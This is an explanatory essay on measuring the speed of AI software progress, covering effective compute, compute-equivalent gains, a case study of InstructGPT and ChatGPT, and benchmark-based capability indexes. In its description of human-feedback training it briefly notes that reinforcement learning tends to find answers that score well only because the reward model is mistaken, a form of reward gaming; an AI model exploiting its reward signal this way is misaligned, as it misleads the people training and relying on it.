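# Why the speed of AI software progress is hard to measure

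## What software progress is and what a measurement of it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve partly because developers train them on more and better computer chips. Software progress is the rest of the improvement, which comes from better algorithms, training data and fine-tuning, and from better tools and interfaces around the finished model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) similarly count every source of AI progress other than additional computing as software. Most of the literature calls this "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, thinks that name is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

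Estimates of the speed of software progress range from a factor of about 1.1 a year to a factor of 300 a year, by Ho's count. It helps to know roughly how a language model is built to understand what careful people are trying to compare, and why their estimates differ so much.

### How developers build a language model

The main training run comes first. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The developer feeds the network text and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation a little more likely. Many billions of predictions later, the result is a base model, which captures a great deal about language and the world but can only continue a text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if the text were a quiz.

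Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI never published this figure for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a computing cost of around $50 million.

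Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and train it to give answers that human raters prefer. More recently, they have also trained models on problems with checkable solutions, rewarding reasoning that reaches the right answer. In the cases Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Reasoning has since made post-training far more important, but developers publish so little about how much compute it uses that Ho could not estimate a reliable trend.

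The model itself only takes in text (or images) and puts out text. A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and ordinary code around it. For example, a scaffold might run code the model has written and return any error message, connect the model to a web browser, or collect fifty answers and submit the most common one. The last part is the interface, the chat window or code editor where a person uses the system.

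The chips, their number and their speed count as hardware. Software includes the design of the network, the optimisation procedure, the choice and cleaning of the training text, all of post-training, the scaffold and the interface.

Some changes are hard to classify as either software progress or added compute. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite low-level code and bring the share back to 60%. Byrnes would rather count this 1.5-fold gain as more compute than as software progress, because anyone who also counts the new chips at full capacity will have counted the same gain twice. Scaffolds also blur the line. Generating fifty answers and picking the most common takes about fifty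 times as much inference compute (the computing done when a model is used) as generating one, so some of the gain that seems to come from a scaffold's design comes from extra hardware time.

### Scaling curves and effective compute

Suppose a developer keeps its methods fixed and trains a series of models that differ only in scale, each with ten times the compute of the one before. A scaling curve is the line through these models' results on a graph with performance on the vertical axis and compute on the horizontal axis, where each tenfold increase in compute takes up the same width. The curve usually rises, and for some measures of performance it is close to straight over a wide range of compute. Each set of methods has its own curve.

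In the simplest case a better method has a curve of the same shape, further to the left. One can read that shift horizontally, as the same performance for less compute, or vertically, as more performance for the same compute. Effective compute captures the horizontal reading in a single quantity:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the software, set to 1 for a reference year or method. If A is 4, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model as good as the reference methods would produce with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

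Modest gains in software efficiency multiply the much larger growth in computing. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and their measure of software efficiency had improved 25-fold. They warned that the combined estimate was the most speculative part of their paper.

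Forecasters need to estimate software efficiency, A, because knowing the future of chips and budgets gives them only physical compute, C. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts with a guess at how much compute would have been enough, with 2020 methods, to train AI able to do essentially all cognitive work. His median is 10^36 FLOP, far beyond the largest training runs of the time. He then simulates when the largest run will reach that much effective compute, which is software efficiency times operations per dollar times dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. He assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years. That was deliberately cautious, since most measurements in narrower fields pointed to a doubling every one to two years, and he estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring his date for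 such AI forward by two to five years. The rate matters just as much to whether AI could speed up its own development. Davidson and Houlden hold computing constant in their model of that feedback loop, so that only software can improve.

### The comparison that nobody ran

Training compute is recorded, at least inside the company that paid for it, but software efficiency is not recorded anywhere. The software efficiency, A, of a 2026 model relative to 2020 is the compute that 2020 methods would have needed to match it, divided by the compute its developer actually used. The developer's compute may be available. The compute that 2020 methods would have needed was never measured, because nobody with that much compute would use it to train a model with outdated methods.

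Hernandez and Brown tried to specify the imaginary model. They defined effective compute by how much more efficient it is to train the important models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up the models of 2012 until they performed as well. Scaling up, in their definition, includes more compute, the extra parameters that go with it, enough extra data to keep the network from merely memorising its examples, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge computing budget, but gave up the idea because nobody can observe it. They remarked that one could approximate it by having clever physicists and mathematicians work without access to modern results, though this would be very expensive.

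Davidson uses a different counterfactual, in which experts from 2020 get two to five years to experiment with the new amount of compute before they design their training run. They would presumably discover some of the improvements that the field actually made after 2020. The old methods therefore do better than in Hernandez and Brown's counterfactual, and the inferred software efficiency is smaller. Neither choice is wrong, but two researchers who agreed on every fact about every model could still report different rates of progress because they assumed different amounts of time for experimentation.

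Researchers usually get around the problem by training a family of small models with the old methods, plotting their scaling curve, and extending it to sizes that nobody tried. They can also use records of past models instead of running the experiment, but this does not work very well because, as Ho points out, the records do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day. Either way, researchers have to guess how the old curve continues beyond its last data point.

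### Turning points on a test into compute

For a single software change the corresponding quantity is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues define it step by step. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance. Add the software change and measure again. Then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved methods would have needed to reach the better result. The gain is C′/C. (Strictly, each model should use its compute as well as its methods allow, since a badly proportioned baseline distorts the comparison.)

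If the old scaling curve is a straight line, the gain has a simple formula. Let the score rise by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and let the software change be worth d points at the same compute. To make up those d points by scale alone, the old methods would need d/b tenfold increases, so

gain = C′/C = 10^(d/b)

Now hold the software change fixed at ten points and vary only the slope of the old curve.

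| Points per tenfold increase in compute (b) | Tenfold increases needed (d/b) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | about 3.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 0 | none would suffice | no finite value |

A user would notice the same ten-point improvement in every row. All of the variation comes from how much the old methods gained from scale.

Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with LATS, a scaffold that has a model search through many attempts at a problem and reflect on the ones that fail. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and an earlier scaffold scored 32, so d is 39. For the slope, they used the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training compute they estimated to differ by roughly a factor of ten. This gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call the figure very uncertain because the slope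 is based on only two models. A slope of 20 points would give a gain of about 90, while a slope of 10 would give about 8,000.

Once the old curve is flat, the gain "stops being meaningful", in the words of Davidson and colleagues, because more compute no longer raises the score and so no amount of it is equivalent to the software change. Just short of that limit, the formula still returns a number, often a huge one, which can be misleading. A gain of 100,000 may mean that the software improved greatly, or that extra compute hardly helped on that test.

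A subtler problem arises when the new methods have a steeper curve than the old. Suppose both curves are straight, and at 10^24 FLOP the old methods score 40 and the new ones 50. The old methods gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and the new ones gain 20. The old methods would need ten times the compute to reach 50, which makes the gain 10. But the new methods could reach the old score of 40 with about 3.2 times less compute, which makes the gain about 3.2. As Davidson and colleagues observe, the two definitions are equally valid and agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. For some innovations it clearly is not, and then a single number for A holds only at one size of model.

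### Doing the same for less, and doing something new

An efficiency gain lets developers reach a level of performance with less compute, while a capability improvement lets a system do something it could not do before. Many changes bring both, but the formula works very differently for each. If a change only reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, the old curve passes through the score in question, and one can read off C′ with some confidence. But the old curve may never reach the score for a new ability, in which case there is no C′ to read off.

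Some software improvements can't be matched by any amount of extra training, and agents are the clearest example. A scaffold that lets a model run code, keep notes or browse the web makes possible tasks that no language model can perform without one. Davidson and colleagues therefore think it inappropriate to compare a small model inside such a scaffold with a large one outside it. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. This is sensible and yields a number, but the number leaves out the gain from adding a scaffold in the first place.

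Hernandez and Brown suspected in 2020 that capability improvements were the larger part of progress. They gave the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games. They guessed that scaling it up to play the board game Go as well as AlphaGo did in 2016 could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. If the older method is brute-force search, any modern system has an astronomical advantage. They doubted that such numbers are meaningful and recommended looking at the whole scaling curve in these cases.

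Researchers disagree about how far this objection reaches. Byrnes sets aside some changes as "not really quantifiable" in terms of efficiency, including learning from human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, the handling of images and sound, and tools and interfaces. Ho, by contrast, defines software progress by the compute it saves and gives reasoning models as an example. Davidson's framework goes furthest, representing every improvement in methods as a reduction in the compute required. This amounts to assuming that older methods could always match newer ones with enough compute. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that the forecasting model he built on instead let a forecaster put some probability on no amount of compute being enough.

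Much of the disagreement goes away when the question is about a particular task. If larger models were already passing a mathematics test more often than smaller ones, one can estimate, though with uncertainty, how much extra compute would match the gain from reasoning. No such estimate is possible for giving a model browser access to do an afternoon's work on the web, because models without a browser show no trend with scale to extrapolate. The same software change can therefore have a modest compute-equivalent gain on one task, an enormous one on another and an undefined one on a third, so an average gain depends mostly on which tasks are included.

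### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

A single rate also tends to hide the difference between frontier progress and catch-up progress. Frontier progress is what new methods add for the largest and best models. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) separates the two, which need quite different evidence.

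Catch-up is easier to observe than frontier progress. In their best-known result, Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet with 44 times less compute. AlexNet was the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. This catch-up could be measured because both networks in the comparison existed. Hernandez and Brown's definition of effective compute describes frontier progress, and it involves imaginary giant models from 2012. Scher points out that if somebody had trained such a model in 2012, researchers today could compare it with later models that match it with less compute, but they would be measuring catch-up.

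Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image recognition, because it starts with AlexNet and excludes the progress that first made AlexNet's level of accuracy possible. Any catch-up rate has this limitation, because it starts after the capability has already improved.

Either rate can be the faster one. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the thing can be done and often roughly how, and they can use the leading model to produce training data for a smaller one, which is called distillation. Ho shows why the simple equation E = A × C fails when distillation is involved. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation may let a much smaller run match its result. This looks like a large gain in software efficiency, but another run of 10^25 FLOP would not necessarily get any further than the first. The usual accounts also leave out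 the compute that went into the larger model, which makes the smaller one look more efficient than it is. Scher describes how frontier progress might instead be faster. If returns to compute fall off steeply for the largest models, then matching a new method by scale alone would take a vast amount of compute, so the method would count as a very large multiplier.

The catch-up rate is relevant to how soon small groups will be able to get a dangerous capability, while the frontier rate is relevant to how far AI could advance on a fixed stock of chips. Effective compute does not distinguish between the two rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model, lists this among the concept's limitations but still treats the concept as useful enough to build on.

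### What a method has to supply

Ho says that an estimate based on past models needs a measure of each model's capabilities, its training compute, and its release date. Every way of measuring software progress needs these three things and a counterfactual, which is some account of what other methods would have achieved with other amounts of compute.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered effective compute as a yardstick for regulation and found no agreement on which capability score to use or when in a model's life to measure it. Test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, improves smoothly with compute but may have little to do with what the model is useful for. Tests of practical ability are closer to real use, but their scores can jump instead of improving smoothly. Results also depend on fine-tuning and on whether the tester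 lets the model think step by step. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute for now.

The compute figure is often an outsider's estimate, and it may cover only the main training run. Dates are less of a problem, although a release date can come months or years after a method was invented.

The counterfactual is the hardest part to obtain, and there is no neutral way to choose it. Even someone prepared to retrain old models has to decide which old methods to start from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that where gains grow with scale, this choice strongly affects the measured rate of progress.

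## The step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT as a test case

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is probably the best-known software improvement in the history of AI. It is a good test for compute-based measures of progress because OpenAI had already published a careful experiment on the main method behind it. Several of the people who built it have also described how it differed from the company's earlier models, and they thought the differences were fairly small.

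### What OpenAI changed

GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model. OpenAI sold access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send text to a model and get text back. To get an answer, a customer had to write a passage that the answer would naturally continue, often with a few worked examples at the top. In January 2021 OpenAI began offering an early version tuned to follow instructions. A year later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that such models, called InstructGPT, were now the default for API customers.

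OpenAI finished training a new base model, GPT-3.5, in early 2022 and sold tuned versions of it to developers that year. It made one of them, text-davinci-002, by fine-tuning the model on human-written answers and on the model's own highest-rated answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, added reinforcement learning from human feedback and came out two days before ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2022).

OpenAI (2022) reported training ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but slightly different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT on a web page that anyone with an account could use for free.

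Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI added a new base model, better post-training and a new product. The new base model probably raised test scores. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that two GPT-3.5 models clearly beat text-davinci-001, a tuned GPT-3, on most tests of language understanding. Of the last step, John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who then ran OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

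### How learning from human feedback works

InstructGPT is the best-documented part of this history. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors. The researchers collected good answers to about 13,000 prompts from the contractors and OpenAI's customers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

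For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score r. The scores have a definite meaning:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a rater should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

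The tuned model then generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning procedure made high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this procedure tends to find answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken about them. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β log(p_new / p_imitation)

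The two p's are the probabilities that the current model and the earlier imitation model assign to the answer, and β was 0.02. An answer that the imitation model would almost never write is worth producing only if its score is much higher. The early runs also lowered results on several public tests, so for the final version the researchers mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text.

Imitation training for the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one of these is 10^15 operations a second for a day) and the reinforcement learning took 60, while GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Post-training therefore used about 1.8% as much compute as the original run, with the contractors' pay as an added cost. Anyone who tracked progress by adding up training compute would have missed almost all of the change. The amount of post-training compute doesn't measure the improvement either, since the same 1.8% could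 have produced none.

### What the raters preferred

In the main test, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences.

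GPT-3 had about 135 times as many parameters as the small model that beat it. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the ratio of training compute is similar. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback improved helpfulness more than "a 100x model size increase". Expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the result is at least 100 for the small model. The gain for the large model is unknown, because measuring it would require untuned models much bigger than GPT-3.

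The figure may be inflated. The paper's abstract opens by noting that a larger model is not automatically better at doing what its user wants. If so, the scaling curve for this kind of helpfulness is rather flat, which exaggerates any gain measured against it.

Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons. OpenAI noted in its launch post for ChatGPT that trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive, though such answers are not necessarily better.

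### The same change on public tests

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on standard language tests, so one can repeat the calculation with those scores. The last column below gives the multiple of its training compute that GPT-3 would have needed to match the largest InstructGPT model, estimated from the slope of the scaling curve between GPT-3's two larger versions. A value below 1 means that tuning lowered the score as much as cutting GPT-3's training compute to that fraction would have.

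| Test (points out of 100) | GPT-3, 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic), no examples in the prompt | 20.0 | 27.5 | 15.2 | about 0.004 |
| DROP, with examples | 30.1 | 35.3 | 33.3 | about 0.3 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 35.5 | 39.9 | 36.8 | about 0.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending), with examples | 67.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 | about 2 |
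| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors), with examples | 18.6 | 25.1 | 68.9 | several billion |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another), with examples | 68.2 | 61.4 | 76.5 | no finite value |

None of these figures is very reliable, because each slope comes from only two models. On RTE, the larger GPT-3 did worse than the smaller one, so this method implies that no amount of extra compute would close the gap. Still, the figures vary far too widely for noise to explain the spread. On DROP without examples, the largest InstructGPT model scored below even the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got 17.7, although the same training had let a small model beat an untuned one 135 times its size with human raters.

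The raters' hundredfold gain does not fit easily into the equation for effective compute. A version of GPT-3 trained with 100 times the compute should do better on every test where GPT-3 improves with scale, but InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two such tests, translation and DROP.

Raters' preferences and test scores differ partly because they cover different work. Classification and question answering, which are easy to grade automatically, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

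### Counting users

Measured by number of users, the change was very large. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports that GPT-3 had a million users within two years of release, while ChatGPT reached a million in five days and 100 million in two months. Even people at OpenAI did not expect this. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes a press report that some of the staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

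Two years is about 150 times as long as five days. The similarity to the raters' hundredfold figure is a coincidence, because that figure is a ratio of model sizes and this one is a ratio of waiting times. Converting users into compute would require knowing how many people a tenfold larger GPT-3 would have attracted on the same terms and with the same publicity, and no such data exist. A larger model might well have attracted no more users, since it would have been no easier to use if newcomers still had to choose a "frequency penalty" on its web page.

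User numbers also depend on many things besides the model. ChatGPT was free, whereas API customers paid for what they used, and for most of the InstructGPT project OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list. Publicity also led to more publicity, and Schulman recalled a "crazy period" when screenshots of the chatbot filled his Twitter feed. Timing may have helped too, because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had just got the public interested in AI. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI did not understand what had made ChatGPT go viral and that he would love to know.

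Conversely, abilities can improve while the public hardly notices. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reports that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in software projects, rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Many people at the time thought chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4, because they had no reason to ask for graduate-level science or repairs to a large program.

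### What the chat page contributed

A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence makes the strongest claim for the importance of the interface. It describes InstructGPT and ChatGPT as the same basic technology and attributes the difference between them essentially to presentation, user experience and marketing. Before ChatGPT, anyone with an OpenAI account could try InstructGPT in the Playground, a page with settings for temperature (how random the output is), stop sequences and various penalties. These settings are useful to experts but intimidating to everyone else, and ChatGPT hid them and gave users a text box instead.

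That goes a little too far. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the conversational training data had "a big positive impact". Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning (apparently text-davinci-003). Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he thought a chat page around that model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. But he remembered the model as good at writing and poetry, and weaker on facts and on recognising the limits of its knowledge.

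An experiment could have separated the two contributions. OpenAI could have randomly assigned new users to either text-davinci-003 or the ChatGPT model, in either the Playground or the chat page, all at the same price, and counted how many finished what they came to do and how many returned a week later. Comparing the two pages for the same model would show the effect of the interface, and comparing the two models on the same page would show the effect of dialogue training. Nobody seems to have published anything like it. The nearest substitute is the week in which both models came out, but text-davinci-003 was a paid product for developers and ChatGPT was free to the public, so price, audience and publicity differed along with the interface.

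Even a clean experiment would underestimate the effect of the chat format, because the format had already improved the model. Schulman told Patel that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task, confusing both for the model and for the people labelling its data. Most people have an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Once OpenAI settled on chat, its raters could judge answers more easily and the model behaved more sensibly. Chat also lets users correct a bad answer by asking again, a benefit that a test with one question and one answer would not measure.

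Product design and training have since become harder to separate. OpenAI says that GPT-5 came with a router that picks the model for each query, and that the company keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer.

### Whether the abilities were new

In early 2022, OpenAI wrote that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts. It reasoned that training with less than 2% of the original compute and data could not teach the model much.

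There is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. Over 96% of the tuning data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French, which it must have learned from GPT-3's original training text. GPT-3 could also do some of the same tasks, though erratically, and answered one of the researchers' questions about a piece of code roughly half the time. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked what fine-tuning had done to GPT-3. A commenter replied that the base model could already follow instructions, and showed that a simple prompt was enough to make it do so.

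The best evidence comes from a small contest in which two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a customer's request so that plain GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. With the winning text in place, InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 of the same size fell from 85% to 71%, or from odds of about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. If these odds multiply, as they do in the reward model's formula, the prompt alone improved GPT-3's odds by a factor of about 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, an hour or two of writing with no training achieved nearly half of what human feedback did.

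A forecaster who accepts this reading should not project the hundredfold gain forward as a yearly rate, because a developer can unlock an ability only once, and the abilities available to unlock depend on the base model.

The opposing argument is that an ability nobody can use has no effect on the world. Students don't hand in essays from a model that answers their question with more questions, and companies don't build products on one. Reliability matters too. When customers asked for summaries or for answers based on a given text, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish a ten-step job about once in a thousand tries. One that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about six times in ten, so it seems unreasonable to say that both models can do the job.

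It is also unclear when a model "already" has an ability. A base model will produce almost any text if the prompt is clever enough, so the claim needs a limit on the user's skill and effort. In 2020, GPT-3 could follow instructions fairly well if an expert spent up to an hour on the prompt, but not if someone just typed a question and pressed return. Even experts did not always see what the models were good for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that nobody at the company had found the chatbot really useful, and OpenAI shelved it for a while in the autumn of 2022, as Willison (2025) recounts.

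The better reading depends on what one wants to forecast. ChatGPT was a very large step for jobs, misuse and political attention, which depend on what ordinary people can get a system to do. It was a much smaller step in how far AI researchers could push their models on a fixed stock of chips, because those researchers could write good prompts and already had access to the models.

If tuning only brings out abilities a model already has, its gains should shrink as developers get better at it, but they had not run out by 2024. Patel told Schulman that the then-current GPT-4 was about 100 points above the original on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which means people would prefer its answers about 64% of the time. Schulman said most of the improvement came from post-training, although OpenAI had already tuned the original GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it.

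## Benchmarks, capability indexes and time horizons as measuring scales

Measuring a rate of progress requires a scale with equal intervals. We can only say that AI improved faster this year than last year if one unit is the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The GPT-4 of 2024 was rated 100 Elo points above the original. A gain of that size multiplies the odds that a person prefers the model's answer by about 1.8, wherever the model starts on the scale. But Elo points have equal intervals only as a measure of how often one model beats another, and a model that wins 64% of comparisons might be far better at mathematics or just a little more polite.

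Most measurements of progress use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

### Why percentages make a poor scale

A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling. Random guessing gets 25% on average on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model short of 100%. Near either end, models of different ability get nearly the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

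Between a test's floor and ceiling, equal gains in score can also reflect unequal gains in ability. Suppose a test has 70 questions at the level of a school exam and 30 at the level of a research article. The score of a model that improves steadily will rise quickly to about 70%, stay there for a long time, and then start to rise again. The choice of questions causes both the fast rise and the plateau.

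Benchmarks also saturate quickly, which means scores have little room left to rise. On SWE-Bench Verified, the software test from the previous section, this happened after a single year's gains. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A test that distinguishes models for only one year can't show a five-year trend. Saturation also inflates compute-equivalent gains, because it flattens the old methods' scaling curve.

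### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

Schools have a similar problem when they want to compare students who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty at the same time. Ho and colleagues applied a simple version of it to AI models, and their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The central equation gives the score one should expect from a model on a benchmark:

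expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. One can also solve the equation for capability, given a score s:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Researchers have only the scores and must find all the C's, D's and α's from them together. A small example with invented numbers shows how they can do this. Models A and B have taken both an easy test and a hard one, while model C has taken only the hard one.

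| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | not taken (95% predicted) | 88% | 3 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A's score of 73% then implies a capability of 1, and B's 88% implies 2. B scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. A's capability is one unit below that difficulty, so its score of 12% on the hard test implies a slope of 2. Model C scores 88% on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. The equation also predicts what C would have scored on the easy test.

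By this measure, the step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C. On the hard test, each step adds 38 points. On the easy test, the first step adds 15 points and the second adds about 7, because C's score is getting close to the maximum.

Real scores are noisy and never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared errors. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to link the benchmarks. They used WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to set the scale's zero and unit. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of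 174 on this scale in November 2026. Calling it 16% more capable than GPT-5 would be wrong, because the percentage depends on where zero is set.

Slopes differ widely between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two tests with the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same 60-percentage-point gain therefore represents almost three times as much improvement on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

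In the 2025 data, the best models gained 0.55 of the original units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, although the fitting procedure used no release dates or training compute figures. Researchers can combine such capability scores with compute figures to estimate the speed of software progress.

The fit is weakest at the top of the difficulty scale. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat, low part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

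### What a single number leaves out

The equation assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and defend it as the simplest thing to try first. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation's predictions account for about 81% of the variation in actual scores on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This is weak evidence that the two companies were training for different things.

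The assumption that a single scale can measure ability fails more badly when people are included. Most people find ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles easy but can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single ranking can therefore order people and these models correctly on both tests.

Benchmarks capture a software improvement only to the extent that they test it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being excellent in its field. It now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help with specialisation but not with measuring general usefulness. ChatGPT would probably have barely changed the ECI, since Schulman recalled that its scores on standard benchmarks were similar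 to those of its predecessors. The index also excludes Elo-style rankings, because it requires benchmark scores between 0 and 1. Human preferences therefore contribute little to it, although they showed the largest benefit from InstructGPT's training.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index. One purpose of the change, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, was to produce better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The old procedure found the single best-fitting set of values, while the new one finds the range of values that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI reports the average of that range for each model, along with a 90% interval. Each benchmark gets its own level of noise, so the fit can give less weight to erratic tests. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes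 models tested only on benchmarks that were far too easy or far too hard for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The revision kept the logistic curve and the single number. The curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. If a model's capability were estimated from a single test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% would place the model 33 points above the test's difficulty, and a score of 99% would place it 22 points above. The cutoff is a convention, and it matters more as more tests saturate.

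### Measuring difficulty in human working time

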